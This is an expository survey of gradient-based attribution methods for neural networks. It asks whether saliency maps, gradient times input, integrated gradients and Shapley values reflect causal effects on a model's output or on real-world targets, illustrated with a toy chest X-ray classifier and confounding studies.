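# Do gradient-based attributions track causally relevant input features?

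## What a gradient attribution computes, and two meanings of causal relevance

Gradient-based attribution methods are used to explain individual predictions of a neural network. They score each input feature, such as a pixel in an image or a column in a table, for its part in a prediction, based on the rate at which the network's output changes as that feature changes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe an attribution as a vector that divides the credit for a prediction among the features. For an image classifier, the scores usually appear as a heat map, which a doctor might compare with her own reading of an X-ray to see whether the model relied on the right part of the image.

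Readers naturally take the bright pixels in such a map to be causally relevant, which can mean two things. Editing a feature in the input may change the model's output, and changing it in the world may change the actual outcome that the model is used to predict. A feature can have either effect without the other, and gradients provide very different evidence about the two.

### From a classifier to its input gradient

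A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The target is the real-world quantity or label that the model should predict. The loss measures the model's error, and is most often the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss.

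Suppose a toy classifier for pneumonia has two features. The first, x₁, is the cloudiness of the lungs on a chest X-ray, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second, x₂, is 1 if a hospital's mark appears in the corner of the X-ray and 0 otherwise. The logit for pneumonia is 2x₁ + 3x₂, and the logit for "healthy" is a constant 2. An X-ray with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1 then gets a pneumonia logit of 4, and softmax gives pneumonia a probability of e⁴/(e⁴ + e²), or about 0.88. If the correct label is pneumonia, the loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13.

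The input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of a model output with respect to each input feature, at one input. The weights stay fixed and only the input varies. Its value depends on the output that the analyst chooses:

| Quantity | Derivative for cloudiness | Derivative for the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia logit | 2 | 3 |
| Pneumonia probability | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Loss, if the label is pneumonia | −0.24 | −0.36 |

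The loss gradient is negative here because increasing either feature makes the correct answer more probable. All three rows rank the features in the same order because the toy model has only two classes. In a classifier with many classes, a feature that raises every logit by the same amount has a nonzero logit gradient but no effect on the probabilities or the loss. The rows also differ in scale. As the probability of the correct answer approaches 1, the derivatives of the probability and the loss shrink towards zero, while the logit's stay at 2 and 3. Sarpong and Commey define the output as the logit, whereas The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* differentiates the softmax probability, so "the gradient" may refer to different quantities in different papers.

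In a linear model, the gradient is the list of coefficients, which is the same for every input, so *Robust Explainability* (2021) treats the parameters themselves as the attributions. A deep network's gradient changes from input to input. At each input, it gives the slopes of the flat surface that best fits the network's output nearby. Gradients are appealing partly because they are fast to compute, since one forward and one backward pass yield the derivatives for all features. Masking features one at a time is much slower and can take hours for a single image, according to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017).

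### Turning a gradient into a score

The simplest score is the gradient's magnitude, |∂f/∂xⱼ|, where f is the chosen output and xⱼ is the feature. A map of these magnitudes, called a saliency map, shows which features would affect the output most if changed slightly. Because the absolute value removes the sign, the map doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, giving xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ. Ancona and colleagues show how much this score can differ from the gradient using a linear model of a person's capital in ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, so an extra dollar adds almost ten times as much in the second. If the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, gradient times input gives $105,000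 and $10,000, which ranks the first investment much higher. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures what another dollar in each investment would add, while gradient times input measures how much of the final capital comes from each.

Gradient times input implicitly compares the actual input with a baseline, or reference input, of zero. In a linear model, the product equals exactly how much the output would fall if the feature were set to zero. In the toy X-ray model, the mark scores 3 × 1 = 3 and the cloudiness scores 2 × 0.5 = 1, which add up to the logit of 4. On a film without the mark, the mark scores 0, even though adding it would raise the logit by 3. In a nonlinear model, the product only estimates the effect of removing the feature.

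Both scores treat pixels one by one, while the features that people care about are seldom single pixels. An object's shape is spread over hundreds of them. The appropriate tool is the directional derivative, which measures how fast the output changes when the whole input moves a little in a direction v:

[f(x + εv) − f(x)] / ε, as ε shrinks to zero.

For a differentiable model, this equals the dot product of the input gradient with v, which is the sum of each pixel's derivative multiplied by that pixel's component of v. Suppose three pixels have derivatives 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, and making an object slightly rounder brightens the first two by one unit each and darkens the third by one. The derivative along "rounder" is 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. A saliency map of the same pixels shows three positive values, which don't reveal that rounding the object lowers the score. Large derivatives can cancel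 in such a sum, and ten thousand pixels with a derivative of only 0.001 each add up to 10 if they all brighten by one unit.

To take the gradient along a meaningful direction, we need to get that direction from somewhere other than the gradient. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, get it from examples. To test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" logit, they collect pictures of striped things and random pictures, train a linear classifier to separate the two sets' activations in one of the network's hidden layers, and take v to be the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Because v is a direction in the space of hidden activations, it need not correspond to any edit a person could make to the pixels, which matters for anyone who wants to check the result by changing an image.

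### Interventions on the model and on the world

Researchers define "causally relevant" using structural causal models. In such a model, each endogenous variable has an equation that computes its value from its direct causes, while exogenous variables come from outside the model and supply the randomness. An intervention, written do(x = a), replaces the equation for x with the value a and keeps the other equations, so only x and the variables that depend on it can change. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) illustrates the reasoning with Bob, whose loan application failed because of bad credit. If his credit had been good, the decision would have been different. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines counterfactual queries in the same way, as asking what the output would have been under an intervention with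 all other external factors held fixed.

A trained network fits this scheme unusually well because anyone with access can inspect all its equations, set a pixel to a chosen value, and rerun the network to see the output. An input feature is model-causal if setting its value in this way changes the output. Each entry of the input gradient is the effect of such an edit per unit of change, as the size of the edit approaches zero and every other feature is held fixed. A nonzero entry therefore proves that the feature is model-causal.

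A zero entry proves much less. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) define three senses in which a feature can be irrelevant to a prediction function. The function may ignore the feature everywhere, the function may ignore it in some neighbourhood of the input, or the derivative may be zero at the input itself. Each condition implies the next, but not the reverse. They also computed saliency maps for handwritten zeros, and the maps were close to zero for the digits that the network classified most confidently, although the network plainly depended on the pixels.

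Sarpong and Commey class all gradient-based methods as associational, and say that they become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. They have in mind an intervention on a feature outside the model. Raising a person's income in the world may also change her savings and her address, so three of a loan model's inputs would then differ. A gradient with respect to income holds the other two fixed, so it does not measure that effect. But their label does not fit an edit made directly to the model's input, because the derivative of a known function does not involve a data distribution, a point Raskutti and colleagues make about this whole kind of relevance.

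The equations that describe cause and effect in the world can't be read off a computer. A feature is world-causal if changing its value in the world changes the target. A spurious feature correlates with the target in the training data without causing it, and the correlation may not hold elsewhere. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) give the example of a car classifier that relies on the highway in the background. They point out that nothing in ordinary training prevents this. The loss rewards accurate prediction, and a highway that nearly always appears with a car predicts cars very well.

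### The hospital's mark

Suppose the hospital that stamps its films in the X-ray example also treats sicker patients. The hospital then influences both the mark and the rate of pneumonia, so the mark predicts the disease without causing it. An attribution that gives the mark a gradient of 3 is correct about the model, because adding the mark to a clean film raises the logit by 3. But adding it has no effect on whether the patient has pneumonia.

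The attribution gives no information about whether the stamp causes pneumonia. If the stamp carried an infection that caused pneumonia, but the numbers in the data set were identical, the same training procedure would produce the same classifier, with the same gradient of 3.

Whether a feature is world-causal depends on exactly what the target is. If the target is the disease, lung cloudiness is a symptom, and adding it to the film would not make anyone ill. If the target is the label that a radiologist assigns after looking at the film, cloudiness is a cause of that label. Medical data sets commonly take their labels from radiologists' reports.

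Real medical data can resemble the toy example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained to identify an X-ray's source was correct for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined X-rays from these two sources. The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, and guessing gives 0.5.

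They then built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the two sources. When the two sources had equal pneumonia rates, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.739 on new films from the same sources and 0.732 on films from the third source, in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on new films from those sources and 0.641 on the Indiana films. This is good evidence that the classifier used a film's source to predict pneumonia.

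The study by Zech and colleagues is weaker evidence about the mark, a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Their heat maps highlighted the token, but they made the maps from the network that identifies hospitals, not the one that diagnoses pneumonia. Most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital even without the token.

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) shows why attention to a mark is not enough to establish that the mark affects the prediction. Muhumuza and Kalenzi found a component of an image network that concentrated on corner text in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. When they disabled it and two similar components in a diagnostic network, predictions changed for 9.8% of the films on which it had concentrated on the corner and 11.7% of the others, no detectable difference. They conclude that other components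 carry the same information, but their experiment does not rule out that the text had little influence on the diagnosis to begin with. They erased the text but recorded only the attention. Recording the diagnosis would have tested directly whether the text is model-causal.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists other spurious features in medical images, including surgical skin markings and the make of an MRI scanner. Chest drains are another example. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung, so they show up on the X-rays of patients who have one. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a network with an AUC of 0.940 for collapsed lung on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on X-rays without. If such a network treats the drain as a sign of the condition, the drain's gradient is positive,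 even though inserting a drain relieves the condition.

### Predictive relevance and causal relevance

Much of the literature contrasts causal relevance with a further property, predictive relevance. Raskutti and colleagues define the predictive relevance of feature j as R*₋ⱼ − R*, where R* is the lowest average loss that any model in a chosen class can reach with all the features, and R*₋ⱼ is the lowest without feature j. They define causal relevance as the largest distance between the distributions P(Y | do(Xⱼ = a)) and P(Y | do(Xⱼ = b)) over all pairs of values a and b, where Y is the target. A feature is causally irrelevant if the target's distribution is the same whatever value an intervention gives the feature.

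| Kind of relevance | The feature is irrelevant if | The hospital's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Functional (the model's output) | the model's output never depends on it | relevant |
| Predictive (the best attainable loss) | the best model without it does as well as the best model with it | relevant, unless the rest of the film reveals the hospital |
| Causal (the target) | setting it to any value leaves the target's distribution unchanged | irrelevant |

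Gradients address the first row. The second row concerns the best possible models rather than the trained one, so a trained model can depend heavily on a feature that has no predictive relevance. Raskutti and colleagues give a simple example in which two features are exact copies of each other and the model averages them. Each has a gradient of ½, but removing either one leaves the best achievable prediction unchanged, because the other carries the same information. The metal token may be a similar case, since much of the film reveals the hospital.

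A feature can have predictive relevance without causal relevance, or the reverse. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, simulated small causal systems and compared a standard importance score for tree-based models with the true effect of intervening, E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)], the change in the target's average when the feature moves from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. A feature that the target causes had high importance but no effect. In a chain where X₁ influences X₂ and X₂ influences the target, X₁ had low importance but a large effect, because X₁ adds little to the predictions of a model that already has X₂ as an input. Gradients can mislead in the same way. If a model simply outputs X₂, its gradient for X₁ is exactly zero, and a reader who concluded that X₁ has no effect on the target would discard a real cause. *CAS* (2026) likewise warns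 that scores from popular explanation tools can be higher for a mere proxy than for a feature where intervening would work.

### Four views and three disputed points

Researchers disagree about what gradients are good for. On the most modest view, an input gradient correctly measures how the model's output would change if the input changed slightly, and should not be used to conclude anything more. The developers of integrated gradients argue on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog that small changes are the wrong ones to study, and that a method must sum gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. Others argue that the gradients of ordinarily trained networks point to the wrong features because of how the networks were trained. The most sceptical view is that nothing computed from a model alone can show what causes the target, in part because a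 good model may use suppressor variables, which have no association with the target and help only by cancelling noise in another feature.

The views differ on three questions on which theorems and experiments can provide evidence: whether a score that sums gradients along a path predicts what happens when a single feature changes, whether training leaves causal features with weak gradients, and how closely attributions match the effects researchers measure when they intervene.

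## The view that gradients answer small counterfactual questions about the model

On the counterfactual view, the input gradient describes how the network's output would respond to a very small change in the input. This is the most modest of the four views and the easiest to defend, because it concerns only the network and not what causes the target in the world. Most of its critics accept the mathematics but doubt that the effects of such small changes are worth measuring.

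### From an intervention to a partial derivative

*Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) derives the gradient from the definition of a causal effect. It starts by treating the network as a structural causal model, as does *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025). Each neuron has an equation that computes its value from the neurons in the previous layer, so effects run only from input to output. Exogenous variables set the values of the input neurons and stand for whatever process in the world produced the image or table row.

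Substitution then removes the hidden neurons. Suppose a network has one hidden neuron, h = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1), and its output is y = 4h. Replacing h with its formula gives y = 4 · max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1), where the only variables on the right are the inputs. Repeating this layer by layer turns a network of any depth into a single function f of the inputs, so the only causal arrows left run from the inputs to the output.

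Now take one actual input u, with values u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ. The individual causal effect of do(xᵢ = α) is the output with feature i set to α, minus the original output:

f(u₁, …, α, …, uₙ) − f(u₁, …, uᵢ, …, uₙ).

The effect is "individual" because it concerns this one X-ray or loan application and no average over others. If the new value is uᵢ + ε, dividing by ε gives the effect per unit of change:

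[f(u₁, …, uᵢ + ε, …, uₙ) − f(u₁, …, uᵢ, …, uₙ)] / ε.

As ε shrinks to zero, this ratio becomes ∂f/∂xᵢ at u, because that is how mathematicians define a partial derivative.

In the toy X-ray classifier, the ratio approaches a limit. For a film with the hospital's mark and a cloudiness of 0.5, the probability of pneumonia is 0.881, and its derivative with respect to cloudiness is 0.210.

| Cloudiness set to | Probability of pneumonia | Change in probability | Change per unit of cloudiness |
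|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.953 | 0.072 | 0.144 |
| 0.6 | 0.900 | 0.0195 | 0.195 |
| 0.51 | 0.883 | 0.0021 | 0.208 |

The best argument for this view is that few other counterfactual claims are as easy to check as those about a network's output. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) describes the standard procedure for evaluating a counterfactual, which is to work out the exogenous variables from what actually happened and then apply the intervention. The first step is usually much harder than it is for a network. To say how a patient would have fared without a drug, a doctor would need to know everything else about her that affects recovery. An analyst who has a network and its input already has all the relevant facts and can get the counterfactual output by running the network once more.

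### An exact answer that does not list the causes

Mucsányi and colleagues describe the same experiment on a picture of a cat. Raising one colour value of one pixel from 232 to 233 lowers the "cat" score from 96.5% to 96.4%, so the derivative is roughly −0.1 percentage points per unit. They state as fact that the gradient gives the true rates of change for infinitesimal changes made to each pixel independently.

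They also warn that this fact does not mean the gradient lists the true causes of a prediction. Those causes include all the weights, the entire computation from input to output, and arguably the training examples that shaped the weights. No summary much simpler than the network can reproduce all of that. Saliency maps simplify further. One common recipe adds up the absolute derivatives for a pixel's three colour channels and caps the brightest 1% of pixels, which makes the picture easier to read but has no causal meaning.

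Chattopadhyay and colleagues doubt that gradients identify the influential features, and prefer to use an average causal effect. They consider the function f = x₁x₂ at x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1,000, where the output is 5,000. The derivatives are 1,000 for x₁ and 5 for x₂, so the gradient ranks x₁ far higher, but they say x₂ contributes more.

Their own ranking is open to question, because setting either feature to zero removes the whole 5,000 and raising either by 1% adds 50. As with the two investments, the ranking depends on which changes the analyst compares. A gradient compares equal, tiny steps in whatever units the features have.

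### The assumption that inputs do not cause one another

The derivation keeps every other input at its actual value while feature i changes. This is the correct intervention only if changing feature i does not change the other inputs, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues state as an assumption. Inputs may still be correlated, as long as the correlation comes from a common cause outside the network. For example, neighbouring pixels tend to look alike because they show the same object, but painting over one patch of a picture leaves the pixels next to it unchanged.

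The assumption that other inputs stay fixed fails for a network that uses its own outputs as later inputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained such a network on NASA flight data, using its prediction for one moment as the input for the next. Changing an early input changes the later ones, so a derivative that holds the later ones fixed misses part of the effect. For such networks, they rerun the whole sequence after each intervention. A language model that writes a sentence word by word has the same structure.

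Inputs can also cause one another in the world. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. Status affects education, and both affect job role, but an ordinary network has no connections between its inputs, so it can show only the direct effect of status. Suppose the prediction is status plus twice education, and each extra unit of status in the world adds half a unit of education. The gradient for status is 1, but raising someone's actual status by one unit would raise the prediction by 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.

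Reddy and colleagues address this by adding connections between the input neurons and training them along with the rest of the network. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) leaves the trained network unchanged and fits a separate model that predicts each feature from its known causes, then uses the chain rule to pass credit back along the causal graph. The motivating case is gene regulation, where one gene's product, a transcription factor, controls the activity of another gene. Ordinary gradient methods tend to give the controlled gene the higher score, and the new method shifts credit toward the controlling gene.

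The method of Michiels and colleagues, unlike the plain gradient, can give a nonzero score to a feature that the network ignores if that feature influences one the network uses. The score therefore depends on the causal graph and the extra model as well as on the network. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute whether attributions should include such dependencies, and they recommend including them when the aim is to understand the process that generated the data. For other aims, the direct effect may be the right thing to measure. Reddy and colleagues, for example, say that for fairness, status should have no direct effect on predicted income, though it may have an indirect one through education and job role. The plain gradient is the appropriate way to check for a direct effect.

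### Changing the input instead of the person

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, offer a way to defend the gradient without assuming anything about causes in the world. They separate the true features of a person or object from the numbers entered into the algorithm. A loan applicant's actual income normally determines the number in the form's income field, but a clerk can type 60,000 when the applicant earns 40,000. This changes neither the applicant's savings nor the number in the savings field.

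Feeding the model an altered input is therefore an intervention. Any causal links or correlations between income and savings hold between the true features, which the typed number does not affect. The only causal knowledge the analyst needs is that the inputs determine the output, which is true of any program. This removes the difficulty about status and education, as long as the question is about the program. Janzing and colleagues say explicitly that "output" means the system's output, not a property of the outside world.

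They made the argument about Shapley values, a method from game theory. A Shapley value scores a feature by how much the expected output changes when that feature joins the set of known features, averaged over every order in which the features could join. To compute it, an analyst must fill in values for the features not yet known. The conditional version draws these values from cases that match the known features. The interventional version draws them without regard to the known features, as if someone had set the known ones by hand.

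Their simplest example is a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, in data where both features are 0 or 1 and always equal. The average output is ½. When both features are 1, the conditional version gives x₂ a score of ¼ even though the model ignores it. Learning that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is also 1, so the expected output rises by ½ if x₂ is added before x₁ and by 0 if it is added after, and the score is the average of the two. In the interventional version, setting x₂ to 1 leaves the expected output at ½, so x₂ gets a score of 0. Its gradient is also 0.

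For a linear model, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives a feature's interventional Shapley value as βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient and μᵢ its mean. Since βᵢ is the gradient, the score is the gradient times the feature's difference from its mean. Janzing and colleagues used this formula as the correct answer when they tested interventional and conditional Shapley values on linear models, including models of smartphone motion data. Their tests measure how much the conditional scores differ from the formula, but cannot show that an attribution should report the formula's value.

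In a more informative test, Chen and colleagues trained a model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by different kinds of Shapley value, then replaced up to ten features, one after another, with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. Interventional scores are therefore more useful to an applicant who wants a different decision from this model. The test did not measure whether anyone became more likely to repay.

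Conditional scores did better when the aim was to find causes in the data. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 than the interventional ranking, partly because their model tended to use only one gene from a correlated group. A gene the model doesn't use has an interventional score of zero, even if it is one of the 40. Chen and colleagues conclude that interventional scores are "true to the model" and conditional scores "true to the data", and that the choice between them should depend on the purpose.

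The hospital's mark affects a model's output without causing the disease. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, give conditions that rule out such cases. They prove that the features with a nonzero average effect on the output are exactly the direct causes of the target if four conditions hold: the analyst has observed every relevant variable, no feature is a consequence of the target, the model reproduces the data's conditional probabilities exactly, and the statistical dependencies in the data match the causal graph. The counterfactual view needs none of these conditions because it concerns only the model's output.

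### Inputs that could not occur

Changing one feature alone may produce an input that could never occur. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) considers a model with three features, where the third is always the product of the other two, x₃ = x₁x₂. Changing x₁ while holding the others fixed breaks this rule and creates a case absent from the training data. The output then depends on how the model extrapolates, which may have little to do with what it learned. Kumar and colleagues call such interventions "inherently misleading".

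They were criticising Shapley values, which replace feature values with quite different ones, but tiny changes have the same problem. The models below give the same output whenever x₃ = x₁x₂, so no test on possible inputs can distinguish them. The table shows their gradients at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 6.

| Model | Output | Gradient for x₁ | Gradient for x₂ | Gradient for x₃ | Effect per unit of x₁ when x₃ changes with it |
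|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| x₁x₂ | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 101x₃ − 100x₁x₂ | 6 | −300 | −200 | 101 | 3 |

The gradients differ even in whether raising x₁ raises or lowers the output. A small step keeps the input close to the real data, but dividing by the step size restores the full difference between the models. The models' results match only in the last column, where x₃ changes with x₁ and the input stays possible.

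According to Sarpong and Commey, Aas, Jullum and Løland, who work on risk management, object that interventional scores can be implausibly large for highly correlated features, like the 101 and −300 in the table. People can also exploit this problem. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real inputs but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that a popular explanation tool generates, so the tool's explanations made the models look fair.

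Defenders can reply that the model still has a definite output for an impossible input. The function f that Janzing and colleagues analyse accepts every combination of values, and the three models in the table are different programs that would return different answers if a clerk mistyped x₁. Behaviour on such inputs can matter a great deal. Janzing and colleagues open their paper with image classifiers that fail after seemingly minor changes, and nobody could find those failures by checking only ordinary photographs.

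The reply succeeds if we want to know what the model would do with the altered input, but it is much weaker as an explanation of why the model gave its output for an ordinary one. The large gradients in the table's last row come from two terms that cancel on every possible input, so a reader who took them as a guide to the model's normal behaviour would be badly misled.

Two of the three authors of the 2019 argument later accepted much of the objection. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, still hold that intervening is the right way to fix a feature's value, because conditioning can give credit to features that the model ignores. But they now average only over realistic inputs:

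E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z],

where S is the set of features that the analyst fixes and Z is the region of realistic inputs. In practice, a separate classifier judges which inputs are realistic. The definition requires that some of the altered inputs fall inside Z, so an exact rule such as x₃ = x₁x₂ would have to be loosened a little. For gradients, the corresponding repair is the last column of the table, which an analyst can compute only by knowing how x₃ depends on x₁.

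### What defenders concede

The change that a gradient describes may be too small to matter. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible edit is a step of 1, and the gradient describes a smaller change than that. Mucsányi and colleagues call it "oddly artificial" to ask why a network made a prediction for one image compared with an infinitesimally different one, and see no reason why society would demand an answer. The problem is clearer for the hospital's mark, which is either on the film or not, because a derivative describes what happens when the mark becomes very slightly more present.

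Any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough range, but the gradient alone does not show how wide that range is. Sometimes it is wide enough to be useful. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), the effects of moving each input by one standard deviation correlated strongly with gradient-based scores.

A gradient also measures the effect of changing each feature separately. When both features in f = x₁x₂ are zero, both derivatives are zero, and changing either feature alone has no effect, however large the change. Setting both to 1, however, raises the output to 1, which single-feature effects cannot reveal. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) makes the same point about a network's internal components. Because their effects may not add up, a complete causal account of n components requires testing every combination, which takes 2ⁿ runs, or more than a million for twenty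 components.

Finally, each entry of an image gradient describes the effect of slightly changing a single pixel, which is not a meaningful change on its own. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) instead applies small counterfactuals to meaningful properties of the input, gradually changing one property and measuring how the output responds. This requires a reliable way to edit the property without altering anything else in the image.

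## The view that gradients must be added up over larger changes

A network can depend heavily on a feature yet barely react to a small change in it. The developers of integrated gradients therefore consider the gradient at the actual input a poor explanation of a prediction. Adding up the gradients from a baseline to the input accounts for a change large enough for a person to see, but the analyst has to choose the baseline and the path.

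### The pixels beside the camera

The idea came from a heat map that seemed to highlight the wrong pixels. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) computed input gradients for Inception, a 22-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The network recognised one photograph as a reflex camera with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with the largest gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Either the network was using those pixels unexpectedly, or the gradient was a poor measure of which pixels mattered.

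To decide between these, they blacked out the parts of the image left of and above the camera. The probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so they concluded that the gradient was at fault.

The test shows that the network could recognise the camera without those pixels, but not that the gradient was wrong about small changes. The probability was already 0.9938, so it could rise by at most 0.0062, and blacking out the area raised it by nearly half that amount. All the gradients of such a confident network are tiny, and a heat map shows only their relative sizes, so the brightest pixels may barely matter.

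Sundararajan and colleagues then measured how common this flatness was. They took 30 random photographs, multiplied every pixel by a number α, and raised α from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). For most of the photographs, the probability saturated, or levelled off, at about α = 0.2. Softmax explains part of this, since a probability cannot rise above 1, but the logits and the activations in the network's middle layers levelled off too. Saturation was much less extensive in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein, which was flat only over about the last tenth of the range.

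When the camera photograph was dark, the largest gradients were on the camera itself, and the area above it gained importance as the image brightened. The probability rose mostly while the image was dark, so they considered the gradients of the dark images the better explanation.

### Integrated gradients and completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, reduce the problem to a network with one input and one unit:

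f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

In one example, a network has a single input, x. Its output rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so the gradient and gradient times input both give x a score of 0, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" proposes a rule against this, called sensitivity. If an input and its baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score.

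Integrated gradients satisfy the rule. For an input x and a baseline x′, the score of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the feature's average derivative along that line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature moves. In the one-unit network with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the whole rise in the output.

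On a computer, a sum over m equally spaced points replaces the integral:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m.

If the corner at x = 1 counts as flat, the one-unit network gets a score of 0.8 with ten points and 0.98 with a hundred. Sundararajan and colleagues say that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error below 5%, although they used up to 1,000 for a translation system.

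The scores of all the features add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. This follows from the chain rule. The output changes along the path at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ, and integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives both the total change in the output and the sum of the scores. Completeness means that the scores are in the units of the output. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it gives their size and sign a meaning. Analysts can also use it to check whether m is large enough, because if the sum differs much from f(x) − f(x′), m is too small.

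Integrated gradients can differ greatly in scale from plain gradients. In the 2016 paper, a language model predicted the word "than" after a phrase ending in "claimed more", with a probability of 0.5307. The integrated gradient for "more" was 0.66, compared with a plain gradient of −0.0009. The integrated gradients for all the words summed to 0.5322.

When only one feature differs from the baseline, completeness means that its score equals the effect of setting that feature to its baseline value. This suits on-or-off features such as the hospital's mark, because the score is the difference in the model's output between a film with the mark and one without it.

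When several features differ, completeness fixes only the sum of their scores. Sundararajan and colleagues defend how they divide that sum with a theorem from economics, where economists use the same mathematics to divide a project's cost among its users. Under the theorem, a method must add up gradients along some path if it is complete, depends only on the function the network computes, gives zero to features that don't affect the function, and gives a weighted sum of networks the same weighted sum of their scores. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features that play the same role and have the same values.

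Averaging over several paths also passes these tests, but it can divide the credit differently from integrated gradients, which uses a single straight path. Take f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight path x₁ is the smaller feature, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley values, which average over the orders in which the features can move, give each feature ½, because the output stays at 0 until the second feature moves, and each feature moves second in one of the two orders. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

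### Do the summed gradients find the right pixels?

The main experimental evidence in the 2016 paper comes from removing pixels. For 150 random photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues ranked the pixels by their attributions and blacked out the top 5,000, about a tenth of the image, a hundred at a time. The network's score for its top class fell further when the ranking used integrated gradients than when it used plain gradients. They warn that the altered photographs often look unnatural, and that the score may fall simply because the network never saw anything like them in training.

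The test also favours their method for a reason they do not mention. Integrated gradients multiply by each pixel's distance from black, so they rank bright pixels higher, and blacking out a bright pixel changes the image more than blacking out a dark one. Some of the advantage may come from that multiplication rather than from adding up gradients along the path. A comparison with gradient times input would have separated the two effects.

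A second test used 100 photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. Integrated gradients put a larger share of their total inside the box than plain gradients did in 82 of them, and the share was 8.4 percentage points larger on average across all 100. But a network may rely on the background, and the researchers mention a butterfly image in which the leaf was also highlighted. They found no test that could separate a bad attribution from a bad model or from the side effects of altering the image, so the 2017 paper argues from axioms instead.

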